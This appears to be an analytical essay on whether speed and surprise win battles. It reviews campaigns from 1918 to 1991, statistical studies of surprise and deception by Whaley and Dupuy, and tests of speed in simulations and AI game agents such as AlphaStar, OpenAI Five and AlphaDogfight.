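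Over the next two weeks the Germans advanced up to about 65 kilometers, farther than either side had managed in the West since 1914, but the attack was not decisive. German infantry moved on foot, and its guns and food had to follow across ground that earlier battles had wrecked, while French and British reserves came by train. The Allies also changed their command within six days of the attack, putting the French general Ferdinand Foch in charge of coordinating their armies on 26 March.

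The German commander, Erich Ludendorff, made the defense easier for the Allies on 23 March by sending his three armies in diverging directions instead of concentrating them on the railway junction at Amiens, which they never took. Advocates of a main effort can fairly argue that this dispersal hurt the offensive. Even so, his troops were exhausted by early April. Each side had lost roughly a quarter of a million men, and the Germans could not replace theirs, while American soldiers were arriving in growing numbers. The Germans had broken through the front, but they reached their culminating point before they took anything the Allies couldn't do without.

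### Barbarossa, 1941

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million of its own soldiers. The plan was to destroy the Red Army near the border before it could withdraw into the interior. For some weeks this seemed to work. Tank groups closed a ring near Minsk after six days, and the Germans took around 300,000 prisoners there. Soviet headquarters lost contact with their troops and ordered counterattacks by units that no longer existed, much as Boyd's theory would predict. On 3 July Halder wrote in his diary that the campaign had probably been won within two weeks.

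In the first week of the invasion of the Soviet Union, German tanks covered more than 300 kilometers, a faster pace than Guderian's advance to the Channel. A similar distance in France had taken them to the sea and trapped the best Allied armies, but here it took them about a third of the way to Moscow.

On 11 August Halder wrote that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Soviet state had called up some five million reservists by the end of June, and in the following months it moved around 1,500 factories east by rail. Many of the new divisions were poor, and the Germans destroyed dozens of them, but each one took time and fuel to defeat. Meanwhile, German supplies had to travel hundreds of kilometers on bad roads or on railways that engineers first had to convert to the German gauge.

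Hitler's generals later blamed him for the failure to take Moscow. In August he sent tanks from the central front toward Kiev and Leningrad, and the drive on Moscow resumed only at the end of September. The generals argued that a direct thrust in August would have taken the capital before autumn. It might have, but the central armies were short of supplies that month, and the detour to Kiev captured more than 600,000 soldiers who would otherwise have remained on their flank. The Soviet government might also have fought on after losing Moscow, as the tsar did when Napoleon took the city in 1812.

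On 5 December 1941 the Red Army counterattacked outside Moscow, and the Germans fell back. Soviet losses that year ran into the millions, several times German losses. An attacker that measured success by how many enemy units it broke would have thought itself close to victory from July onward.

### Operation Goodwood, 1944

The British attack in Operation Goodwood never broke through the German defenses. On 18 July 1944, after some 2,000 aircraft had bombed the area, the British sent three armored divisions against the Germans east of Caen, in Normandy. The British had far more tanks and complete control of the air. The German front looked thin, and the bombing stunned the troops closest to it.

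But the German positions were more than ten kilometers deep, with several belts of fortified villages and guns on a ridge behind them, and British intelligence had underestimated their depth. The attackers also had to squeeze across a few bridges and through gaps in a minefield. Their tanks drove fast through the bombed zone and left much of their infantry and artillery behind. By midday the leading regiments stood in open fields under fire from the ridge, and German reserve tanks were arriving. After three days the British had advanced about eleven kilometers and lost around 400 tanks, many of them repairable.

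The British commander, Bernard Montgomery, said afterward that he had meant to pin down German armor so that the Americans could break out farther west. The Americans broke through a week later, in a sector with far fewer German tanks. So Goodwood may have helped to win the campaign, though Montgomery's promises before the battle had led others to expect a breakthrough there.

### Biddle's theory and the Gulf War

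In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle explains such differences by how armies use what they have. He calls the skills that matter the "modern system". Attackers use cover, spread out, suppress the defenders with fire, and advance in small groups that combine infantry, tanks and artillery. Defenders also hide and disperse, arrange their positions in depth, and keep a large part of their force in reserve.

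His theory makes speed a trade-off. An attacker that hurries loses more troops per kilometer because it can't use cover or wait for supporting fire, while one that goes carefully gives the defender's reserves time to arrive. Suppose an attacker with 300 tanks loses 5 per kilometer when it advances carefully at half a kilometer an hour, and 18 per kilometer when it rushes at three kilometers an hour. Suppose also that the defender's reserve needs eight hours to arrive. If the defenses are three kilometers deep, the careful attacker gets through in six hours with 285 tanks. If they are fifteen kilometers deep, it would need thirty hours, so the reserve would arrive first. The rushed attacker would get through those deeper defenses three hours before the reserve arrived, but with only 30 tanks left.

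Biddle chose cases in which his theory and its rivals disagree. At Goodwood the British had the advantage in numbers and machines, so a theory based on either would have predicted a breakthrough, which did not happen. In 1918 the two sides were close to equal on the Western Front as a whole, and technology favored the defense. The Germans still broke through, because their infantry used the modern system and the British defenders had not mastered it. Biddle also tested the theory with statistics on battles and with simulations.

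A historian can measure defense in depth from a map drawn before the battle, so this theory avoids much of the circularity in Liddell Hart's. Training and tactical skill are harder to rate without knowing who won. Shawn Woodford, in The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), reports that Biddle himself admits that predictions based on how forces are used have a poor record too.

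The Gulf War of 1991 looks like the best case for maneuver. After 38 days of bombing, an American-led coalition attacked the Iraqi army in Kuwait on 24 February. Some troops attacked Kuwait from the south while the main force swung through the open desert to the west. The ground war ended after 100 hours. Jennings lists it among the great encircling victories. Fewer than one in 3,000 of the soldiers the coalition deployed were killed.

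Biddle, by contrast, argues that the Iraqis reacted in time. Their commanders noticed the western force, and units of the Republican Guard, their best troops, turned and moved to block it. But when the American tanks arrived, many Iraqi tanks stood behind piles of loose sand, which gave away their positions and didn't stop shells, and few units had posted sentries far enough out. American gunners, whose thermal sights let them see through the blowing sand, destroyed whole units within minutes. In Biddle's view, the new technology let the Americans exploit mistakes that a better-trained army would not have made. He points out that U.S. Marines with older tanks also suffered very few losses.

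The bombing is a rival explanation. It had destroyed a large part of Iraq's equipment before the ground attack, and many conscripts had deserted. The Guard units that fought had suffered less from it than the conscripts at the border, which favors Biddle's explanation, but there is no way to test how the ground war would have gone without the bombing.

### What the cases share

| Campaign | Advance | Defender's depth and reserves | Result |
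|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, 1918 | Up to 65 km in two weeks | Weak at the front, strong reserves arriving by rail | The front moved |
| France, 1940 | About 250 km in a week | Thin at Sedan, and the main reserve had gone north | Armistice in six weeks |
| Barbarossa, 1941 | Over 300 km in the first week | Room to retreat and millions of new soldiers | Counterattack in December |
| Goodwood, 1944 | 11 km in three days | Several belts of defenses, tanks in reserve | No breakthrough there |
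| Gulf War, 1991 | Ground war over in 100 hours | Reserves moved in time but fought badly | Kuwait freed, Iraq's government survived |

Speed worked when the defender lacked depth or usable reserves and couldn't retreat to gain time. The attackers' pace is a much weaker guide to which campaigns succeeded, since the Germans moved about as fast in 1941 as in 1940. In 1918 and 1941 the attackers broke through before the defenders could stop them, but they then had to win before fresh troops arrived and their own forces were exhausted. The breakthrough did little to determine whether they could.

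Five famous campaigns are a small and unrepresentative sample, and other factors varied along with depth. The Soviet state could force sacrifices on its people that a French cabinet probably couldn't. Iraq had plenty of space behind it, but its army couldn't retreat into that space without giving up Kuwait, which it was fighting to keep.

In the French campaign, Britain and France suffered the same defeat in May but responded differently. The Channel separated Britain from the German tanks, so Britain could bring its soldiers home and reshape the contest by fighting on with ships and aircraft. France still had a strong navy and an empire in North Africa, and some of its ministers wanted to continue the war from there, but on 17 June its new head of government, Philippe Pétain, asked for terms.

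## Statistical studies of surprise and deception in battle

Liddell Hart's survey had no comparison group because it left out the indirect approaches that failed. The American political scientist Barton Whaley tried to do better in *Stratagem* (1969), which described 168 military operations, most of them battles, from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. For 53 of them he had specific evidence that there was no surprise and no deception, so he could compare attacks that surprised the enemy with attacks that didn't.

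Whaley defined surprise as a sudden attack that the victim had not predicted, and deception as any act by which the perpetrator intended to mislead. A general who parks dummy tanks outside the wrong town has therefore practiced deception even if nobody is fooled. These definitions avoid some of the circularity in Liddell Hart's rule, because a deception can fail and an attack can surprise its victim without any deception.

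### How often deception works

Whaley's list has 168 cases: 68 that he believed to be nearly all the surprises and deceptions that opened a war, campaign or major battle, 47 selected smaller ones, and 53 with neither surprise nor deception. He added one case too late for most of his tables, so the counts below total 167.

| | Surprise | No surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 74 | 10 |
| No deception | 30 | 53 |

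In Whaley's list of battles, deception led to surprise in 74 of 84 cases, or 88 percent. Without deception, surprise occurred in 30 of 83, or 36 percent, but this second figure means very little because Whaley chose how many battles with neither surprise nor deception to include. If he had included 300 of them instead of 53, the figure would be 9 percent. He acknowledged that his list "grossly under-represented" such battles.

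The 88 percent success rate is also doubtful. Only six cases were already labeled as deception when they reached Whaley. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, following up even faint hints, so he searched harder for deceptions that had succeeded. Failed deceptions may also be harder to find, since a dummy camp that the enemy never noticed might be recorded only in an engineer's diary. Suppose there were 150 deceptions, of which 90 worked, and Whaley found 80 of those but only 10 of the 60 failures. He would report a success rate of 89 percent when the true rate was 60 percent.

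In 1979 Whaley enlarged his list to 232 battles in twenty wars, up to 1973, and a 1980 CIA research paper analyzed it. In the enlarged list, surprise followed deception in 123 of 131 cases (94 percent). The CIA's analysts also split these cases by whether the deception played on the victim's existing beliefs or went against them. The first kind produced surprise in 106 of 110 cases, and the second in 17 of 21.

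This fits Magruder's principle, a rule of thumb that it is easier to get an enemy to keep a belief than to change it. The U.S. Army later adopted it as the first of its ten *Deception Maxims*. The Army's example is the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. The Germans named it "Watch on the Rhine," which sounded like the defensive operation the Americans expected.

The difference between the two groups comes from eight failures, four in each. If the 131 cases were a random sample, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in forty tries, so the gap would be decent evidence for the principle. But the CIA's analysts warned that the list is a convenience sample, made up of the cases Whaley could find and document. Ordinary significance tests can't correct for this, and adding more cases collected the same way wouldn't help.

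In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53 percent of operations, or 12 to 21 of the 40. He contrasted this with earlier estimates of over 80 percent. A list like Whaley's can easily produce the higher figure, because a case had to involve surprise or deception to be included. Of Whaley's 68 large cases, 57 (84 percent) involved deception.

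Forty battles is a small sample. Even with the upper figure of 21, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true share could be nearly 70 percent, though 80 percent is unlikely. Skeffington's result shows how often commanders use deception, but not how often it works. It also suggests that attackers did not use deception in about half of all operations or more.

### Warnings, false alarms and speed

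Whaley found four causes of the surprises he studied: secrecy, the victim's preconceptions, deception, and a victim that fully understood the threat but was physically too slow to respond. The fourth is closest to the idea that a fast attacker wins by outrunning the defender's reserves. Whaley called it rare and could name only one clear example, a feint at Kojo in Korea in 1952, and one possible example, the Inchon landing of 1950. But he thought speed often produced surprise in smaller actions.

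In every case that Whaley studied, the victim had some more or less specific sign that an attack was coming. Defenders lost time mostly in identifying the attack, because they misread the signs or didn't believe them.

False alarms probably made defenders easier to surprise. In Whaley's data, the attacker achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 operations where the defender had already had at least one false alert, compared with 85 of the 143 where it had not. In at least five of those 17, the earlier warning had been accurate when the defender received it, but the attacker then postponed, and the source lost credibility just before it gave another correct warning. Attackers in Whaley's data postponed about 44 percent of the time.

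Whaley's data also contain patterns that are hard to take seriously. Attackers achieved surprise in 12 of 14 operations that began on a Friday, but in only 12 of 25 that began on a Sunday. Whaley had no explanation for the difference. With this many small tables, a few striking results will appear by luck, and the 17 out of 20 result could be partly luck too.

### Casualties and outcomes

Whaley's best-known result concerns losses. In 87 operations with surprise, the attacked side lost on average 14.5 men for every man the attacker lost. In 51 without surprise it lost 1.7. A few mass surrenders account for much of this gap, since prisoners count as casualties. When Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of the cases, the ratios fell to 5.3 with surprise and 1.1 without. Surprise still goes with losses about five times as favorable, and the advantage is largest where the attacker also used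 deception:

| | Cases | Enemy losses for each loss of one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise only | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception only | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

Whaley also graded the intensity of each surprise from 0 to 5. The average ratio rose from 1.1 at grade 0 to 11.5 at grade 5, though it dipped at grade 4. Nearly forty years later he wrote that he had never been comfortable with this crude scale.

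These are averages of ratios, which can mislead even after the extreme cases are removed. If an attacker loses one man for every ten of the enemy's in one battle and ten for every one in the next, the two sides are even, but the average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5 to 1 in the attacker's favor. Whaley noted that adding up all the casualties first would have given still larger ratios, so averaging doesn't fully explain the high figures.

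Circularity is a more serious problem. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley listed a large discrepancy between the two sides' casualties among the clues that surprise or deception had been present. If he used lopsided losses to identify surprise, the two would be associated in his data even if surprise had no effect on losses. He also required that his sources explicitly identify the surprise, which limits the problem. But the sources have their own bias, since a commander who has suffered heavy losses may say, to save face, that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

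Whaley's comparison of outcomes is more useful because it includes the size of the forces. It covers his operations after the First World War:

| Result for the attacker | With surprise | Attackers per defender | Without surprise | Attackers per defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 18 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| About as planned | 28 | 1.1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Below expectations | 17 | 1.4 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Defeat | 4 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.9 |

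In Whaley's sample, 46 of the 67 attacks that achieved surprise (69 percent) went at least as well as planned, compared with 5 of the 34 (15 percent) that did not. The attackers who achieved surprise were hardly more numerous than the others, so numbers can't explain the difference. The size of the gap is less trustworthy, because Whaley hand-picked the operations without surprise and may have included too many bloody failures, which attract more books.

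Surprise didn't always help, though. In the First World War, three attackers achieved surprise and lost despite having, on average, almost six times as many men as the defenders. Whaley left out the most extreme case, the British landing at Tanga in East Africa in 1914, where by his count the British had surprise and an advantage of 114 to 1 but failed to exploit either.

### Dupuy's estimate and the three days

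In 2007 Whaley was still asking whether deception multiplied a force's strength by two, three or some other number. Decades earlier, Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian who built models of combat from historical data, had estimated the effect of surprise. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), he multiplied a force's combat power by about 2.24 for complete surprise and by 1.10 for minor surprise. An army of 10,000 that completely surprised its enemy would then fight roughly like one of 22,400.

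Dupuy thought surprise works by making the attacker more mobile and less vulnerable, and the victim more vulnerable. Woodford, in *Human Factors In Warfare*, adds that defenders can also achieve surprise, most often by ambush. Hannibal did this on a much larger scale at Cannae in 216 BC, where an unexpected defensive maneuver let his outnumbered army surround the Romans.

The effect lasts three days in Dupuy's model and declines by a third each day. The simplest reading is that the extra strength, 1.24 in the case of complete surprise, shrinks by a third of its original size every day:

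| Day | Complete surprise | Minor surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose both sides have 10,000 troops, and the attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's combat power to break the line. If it achieves complete surprise, it has enough power on the first two days but not on the third. With 11,000 troops, it would have 1.55 times the defender's power on the third day, so 1,000 more soldiers would give it another day to break through.

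If the defender brings up 5,000 reserves during the first night and the line has held, the original 10,000 attackers have only 1.22 times the defender's power on day 2, and the crisis is over. If the reserves arrive at the end of day 2, the line has to hold for two days against odds it wasn't built for. On these numbers, the defender has to survive for about two days, or three against the larger force, until its reserves arrive or the surprise wears off. A defender with enough depth can do that even with a slow headquarters.

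The attacker's gains can outlast the multiplier. At Sedan in 1940 the Germans crossed the Meuse on 13 May, so on Dupuy's reckoning they had no advantage from surprise left by the 16th. By then their tanks were driving west through country with almost nothing to stop them. An attacker may also surprise the same defender again on the third day, as Boyd wanted, and the fading of the multiplier would presumably start over.

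Dupuy set these values by judgment, comparing the results of battles in his data with his model's predictions and attributing the difference to surprise. But the difference could also reflect anything else missing from the model. If attackers who achieved surprise also tended to have better junior officers, and the model didn't fully account for that, some of the 2.24 is the effect of the officers. Dupuy never checked the factors against his own data. Chris Lawrence, the Dupuy Institute's president, later ran substantial tests on a larger set of battles.

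Those tests belong to a study that the institute began in 2004 for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. According to Woodford's summary in *Dupuy's Verities*, having more or better information than the enemy increased combat power, but perhaps less than military writers had assumed. Surprise increased it more, on top of any advantage in information. The study also suggested that superior information was useful mainly for preventing enemy surprise, more than for achieving surprise oneself. If so, sentries and scouts would be worth having even for a defender that never plans to attack. The results were tentative, and nobody has funded a follow-up.

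### Is surprise worth more than ten to one?

Jim Storr, the critic of the OODA loop, makes the much bolder claim that surprise normally has "an effect greater than a 10:1 force ratio." A reader's comment under Woodford's article quotes this from his book *The Human Face of War* (2009). On this view, an attacker with surprise usually succeeds whatever the numbers, but numbers matter a great deal otherwise. The reader thinks the figure comes from a British defense ministry memorandum of August 1993, *The Effects of Shock and Surprise on the Land Battle*, but had not seen a copy.

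Whaley's table is consistent with part of this. The force ratio had little to do with the result when attackers had surprise, but when they didn't, the average ratio fell as results went from victory to defeat. The figure for victory without surprise comes from a single battle, however, and the table's averages run only from 0.9 to 2.5, so they can't show what would happen at ten to one.

Storr's claim also seems to contradict Dupuy's factor of 2.24, but the two may measure different things. Dupuy estimated fighting power, while a force ratio can also represent the chance of winning, which rises slowly with extra troops. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) studied 660 battles between 1600 and 1982 and found that attackers won more often as their numerical advantage grew, but that the force ratio is too "probabilistic" to reliably forecast a particular battle.

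Suppose that attackers without surprise win half their battles at even numbers, 65 percent at three to one, and 75 percent at ten to one. If attackers with surprise win 76 percent at even numbers, then surprise is worth more than a ten-to-one advantage, but it changes the result in only about a quarter of the even battles. The comparison with a ten-to-one advantage sounds dramatic largely because adding troops beyond a certain point gains so little.

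Poor records make it hard to test these ideas on larger samples. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, analyzed 601 battles that Dupuy's research organization had compiled for the U.S. Army. They complained of typing errors, omissions and ill-defined categories, and considered even 601 battles too few for some of the statistics they wanted. They also had no figures for each side's strength at intermediate stages of a battle. Without those figures, researchers cannot tell when reserves arrived, so a database like this shows who won but very little about tempo or reaction time.

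Biddle faced a related problem when he tested his theory with regressions on wars and battles, including data derived from Dupuy's. His theory is about how well troops hide and coordinate their fire, which historians seldom recorded in a usable form, so he had to test it indirectly through its consequences. His clearest result is that size predicts victory poorly. Since 1900, the country with the larger economy has won only around 60 percent of wars, and the one with the larger armed forces only about half. Skill could explain much of what size doesn't, but so could surprise, luck and good allies, and his regressions can't cleanly separate these.

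### Strong armies and surprise

The effects of surprise are hard to separate from those of skill. Planning a deception, keeping a secret and moving a corps at night are all difficult, and an army that can do them is probably good at fighting too.

Surprise can appear to help attackers even when it has no effect, if skilled armies achieve it more often. In a hypothetical example, a skilled army and an unskilled one each make 100 attacks. The skilled army achieves surprise in 60 and wins 80 percent of the time with or without it. The unskilled army achieves surprise in 20 and wins 40 percent of the time with or without it. Attacks with surprise then succeed 56 times out of 80, or 70 percent, and attacks without it succeed 64 times out of 120, or 53 percent. The difference of 17 percentage points comes entirely from the armies' difference in skill.

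A better test would compare the same army against the same enemy, with and without surprise. The three battles of Gaza in 1917 come close. The British attacked the Ottoman line there more or less head-on twice in the spring and failed both times. In October, after an elaborate deception, they struck the other end of the line at Beersheba and broke through. But by then they also had a new commander and many more troops and guns, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

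Skill probably does not explain the whole effect. A defender who is asleep, facing the wrong way or in the middle of changing units probably fights worse than one who is ready, and Whaley's attackers got their results without much of an advantage in numbers. But a multiplier near the bottom or middle of Dupuy's range seems easier to defend than one at the top, because better armies, more favorable sources and a biased search all push the estimates up.

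### From a battle to a war

Nearly all these figures are for single battles or operations. Suppose the side that wins at least three of five equal battles wins the war, and each battle has even odds. If surprise raises the attacker's chance in the first battle from 50 to 70 percent and has worn off by the second, the attacker's chance of winning the war rises only from 50 to 57.5 percent.

This calculation treats the battles as independent, which understates the attacker's advantage. Losses in the first battle weaken the defender in the second, and as Lanchester's equations illustrate, an early advantage can grow. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel gained so much from its opening surprise that there was hardly a second battle. Casualties per day were high, but as Whaley points out, the war ended so quickly that Israel won with far fewer casualties than expected.

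His list also includes the German invasion of the Soviet Union and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Both achieved strategic surprise and count as successes in a table of opening operations. But Germany and Japan lost the war to the countries they had surprised, which had the space, factories and time to recover.

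## Simulations and games that vary a player's speed

Surprise and skill are hard to separate in battle records, but in a simulation or a game a researcher can change one side's speed alone. Few researchers have done this. More often they have changed something related to speed, such as whether a defender gets a warning or how many actions a player may take in five seconds.

### Refighting a tank battle from 1991

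On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, a U.S. cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. In a neighboring troop's sector, 18 minutes passed before anyone saw the Iraqis return fire. The Iraqi outposts had sent no warning, and many tank crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters, away from their tanks.

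Researchers later reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) used that record to rerun it under different conditions in Janus, a U.S. Army computer simulation. He could correct two Iraqi mistakes, the missing warning and the habit of parking tanks behind loose piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground. He could also remove two American advantages, the thermal sights that let gunners see more than 1,600 meters farther than the Iraqis in the sandstorm and the control of the air that had led Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles.

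| Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American advantages | U.S. vehicles lost, of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | None | Both | 2 |
| Poor | Yes | Both | About 2 |
| Good | None | Both | 5 |
| Good | Yes | Both | Almost 50 |
| Poor | None | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor | Yes | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor | None | Neither | 40 |
| Poor | None | Both, but the Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

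The first row represents the real battle, in which Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle. The simulated Iraqis lost 86 vehicles in that case and about 30 when they had both good positions and a warning.

Warning is the condition closest to reaction time, and by itself it didn't help the Iraqis. A crew that was awake and aiming from behind a pile of sand still showed up in American sights long before it could see anyone. Good positions alone didn't help much either, because many of the well-dug-in tanks were empty when the Americans arrived. With both, the defenders destroyed more than 70 percent of the attacking force. So shortening R, the defender's reaction time, helped only if the defender could do something useful with the minutes it gained. It also helped more against a weaker attacker. When the Americans had no thermal sights, warning the Iraqis raised American losses from 16 to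 39.

In the last row the Iraqis were as unready as in the real battle, but the Americans attacked in nine groups, three kilometers apart. At 20 kilometers an hour, the last group would arrive more than an hour after the first. The leading groups still destroyed many tanks at long range, but enough survived to shoot back. An attacker can create the same gaps by racing ahead and letting its column stretch out.

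Janus favors the defenders by giving every crew American-quality skills unless the modeler changes that setting, so the Iraqis who dug in and got a warning also shot far better than the real ones. The vehicles also followed their historical routes in every run, so no American commander pulled back after losing his first ten vehicles. The U.S. Army's own runs, which gave the Iraqis a smaller improvement in their positions, produced results closer to the rows with one mistake left. Still, the results of exercises with real crews are consistent with Biddle's. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks almost always beats visiting units with better American tanks.

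### AlphaStar and the limit on actions

StarCraft II is a computer game in which each player builds an economy and commands up to hundreds of units in real time. Professionals take a few hundred actions a minute. Before 2019 the best programs could take tens of thousands, and some saw the whole map at once, yet they lost even to good amateurs.

In January 2019 DeepMind showed AlphaStar, a program that had learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself, beating two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won a live game against a version that had to move its view around the map as people do. He kept flying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept bringing its army home to chase them, which gave him time to build a stronger army.

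Critics said that AlphaStar had won its other games through the speed of its actions. A reader's comment under *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* summarizes Aleksi Pietikäinen's argument that AlphaStar's average rate of useful actions was close to that of the fastest human, but that in a fight it could take two or three times as many. An average hides such bursts. Two players can both average 300 actions a minute, one by making five every second and the other by making three a second for fifty seconds and fifteen a second for the last ten. If the battle takes place in those last ten seconds, the second player fights it at three times the speed of the first. According to Pietikäinen, these bursts let AlphaStar win uphill fights with a badly chosen army.

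In the discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player objected that the argument over action rates misunderstood the game, because being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very fast. A weak player spends seconds on a choice that a professional makes at once. If he's right, removing speed from the comparison would also remove part of the skill. But his objection doesn't answer the complaint about bursts, which concerns how fast a player can click after deciding what to do.

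DeepMind tightened the limits for the final version. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a cap of 22 different actions in any five seconds, or at most 264 a minute. AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It had to decide in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later and sometimes several seconds later, so it could be slow to notice a surprise. Under these limits, it played anonymously on the game's public server and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. An earlier version, which had only imitated human games, was rated above 84 percent under the same cap. Because the cap was the same, the improvement came from further training.

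Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller versions with different caps, and rated each against a fixed set of opponents:

| Cap on actions | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,400 |
| The normal cap | 1,540 |
| Half | 1,536 |
| A tenth | 1,145 |

If these ratings work like chess ratings, the normal version would beat the version allowed a tenth of the actions about nine times in ten. Halving the cap on actions barely weakened AlphaStar, and removing it made AlphaStar worse. This surprised Vinyals and colleagues, who suggested that an agent with unlimited actions might spend its training on perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies.

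This is the closest to a controlled test of speed among the famous game experiments. It suggests that too low an action rate holds a player back, but that speed soon stops being the main limit as the rate rises. Each version learned under its own cap, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a trained player suddenly gets faster. The runs were also short and used one map, with both sides playing the same one of the game's three factions. With more training, an agent with no cap might have overtaken the rest.

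AlphaStar's final ratings rest on 30 games with each faction against people who didn't know they were playing it, so the ratings don't measure how it would do against opponents who had studied it. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who works on StarCraft programs, told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and wasn't close to the level of a world champion.

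### Reaction time in Dota 2 and capture the flag

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, each trying to destroy a building in the other's base. OpenAI's program for it, OpenAI Five, at first reacted in 80 milliseconds. Before a match in August 2018, OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds and reported no evidence that the program played differently. Counting wins at both delays would have made this a good experiment, but OpenAI gave only its impression.

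In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues report that the final program had an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds. People take about 250 in laboratory tests, and probably longer during a game. In April 2019 the program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Without the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, which counted as wins, it won 99.0 percent.

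The program had other advantages. It received all the information available to its team at every step, while a human player has to click around the map for it. The match also allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters and left out some items. But OpenAI Five did not win on speed alone. Berner and colleagues noted that it moved its characters between parts of the map more often than people do, and that it judged precisely when a badly hurt character could risk an attack.

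OpenAI Five's early record shows what happens to a fast attacker that doesn't finish in time. Early versions sought big fights at once instead of saving up resources, and could not recover if the fights went badly. In the matches that Berner and colleagues list from June to August 2018, the program won seven games and lost five. Its wins averaged 22 minutes, with the longest under 32, while its losses averaged 44 minutes, with the shortest almost 36. The sample is tiny and the early opponents were weaker, but the pattern looks a lot like a culminating point. By October the program had learned to win long games too, and beat a professional team in two games of about 48 minutes each.

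DeepMind's *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) measured accuracy and reaction time in a simpler game, capture the flag in a first-person shooter. Agents took 258 milliseconds to fire at an opponent who had just appeared, compared with 559 for people, and hit 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, though their average lead in flags was then about the same. So aim explained part of the advantage. The researchers didn't slow the agents' reactions in the same way, which would have been more useful here. The difference in reaction time between strong and average human players was not statistically significant.

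*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that professional game testers had six hours to find ways of exploiting two of these agents on a complex map, but won only a quarter of their games against the faster agents. The agents weren't learning during those hours, so the testers didn't have to keep up with changes in their play.

### AlphaDogfight

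Boyd's theory began with air combat, so a contest there is a natural test of it. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that DARPA, the U.S. military research agency, set up the trials to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter maneuvers. The trials ended on 20 August 2020. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted them, an agent from the company Heron Systems won the last contest, beating an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, by five fights to none in a simulator.

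If the two had been equally good, the agent would have won 5–0 about once in 32 times, so it was probably better under those rules. It is less clear why. *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits the agent with adjusting "on a nanosecond level" while a human's OODA loop takes longer. That can't be the whole explanation, because an F-16 needs a good part of a second to change its flight path, whoever is flying it. Starting each turn a few tenths of a second sooner adds up over a fight, but deciding a thousand times faster than that would add almost nothing.

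The rules probably mattered too. Training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take certain head-on shots. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the simulation didn't enforce those limits, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger had spent years building habits around the limits, and he thought the agent exploited that. An opponent that doesn't avoid collisions can take shots that a trained pilot wouldn't, which would help even a slow opponent.

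Unlike the agent, Banger could learn during the event. He lasted longer with each fight, and in the fifth he tried a new tactic, taking the fight down to the lowest altitude the rules allowed. He never hit the agent. Five short fights gave him very little time to adapt, so we can't tell whether he would have caught up over fifty.

### Language models and planning staffs

Larger language models usually choose better but take longer, which makes the trade-off between speed and quality easy to see. In 2025 Hao Kang and colleagues had models play the fighting game *Street Fighter* and trade in a simulated market. Giving up some quality for quicker answers often improved the results, but the best balance differed between the two tasks.

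The difference makes sense if lateness causes the poor results. Suppose a large model picks the right move 80 percent of the time and takes two seconds, while a small one picks it 60 percent of the time and takes half a second. If the situation changes every three seconds, both answer in time and the large model does better. If it changes every second, the large model always answers too late and the small one wins easily. Most arguments about fast AI attackers assume the second case, so they depend on how often the attacker can force the defender to find a new answer.

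In a 2025 U.S. Air Force experiment, planning software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about sixteen minutes to produce three, according to Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force. Not all the software's plans were workable. It might, for example, choose a sensor that didn't suit the weather. The Air Force reported that in a later round, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were sound, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made in about 19 minutes. The comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against people in general, but errors seem to be falling along with planning time.

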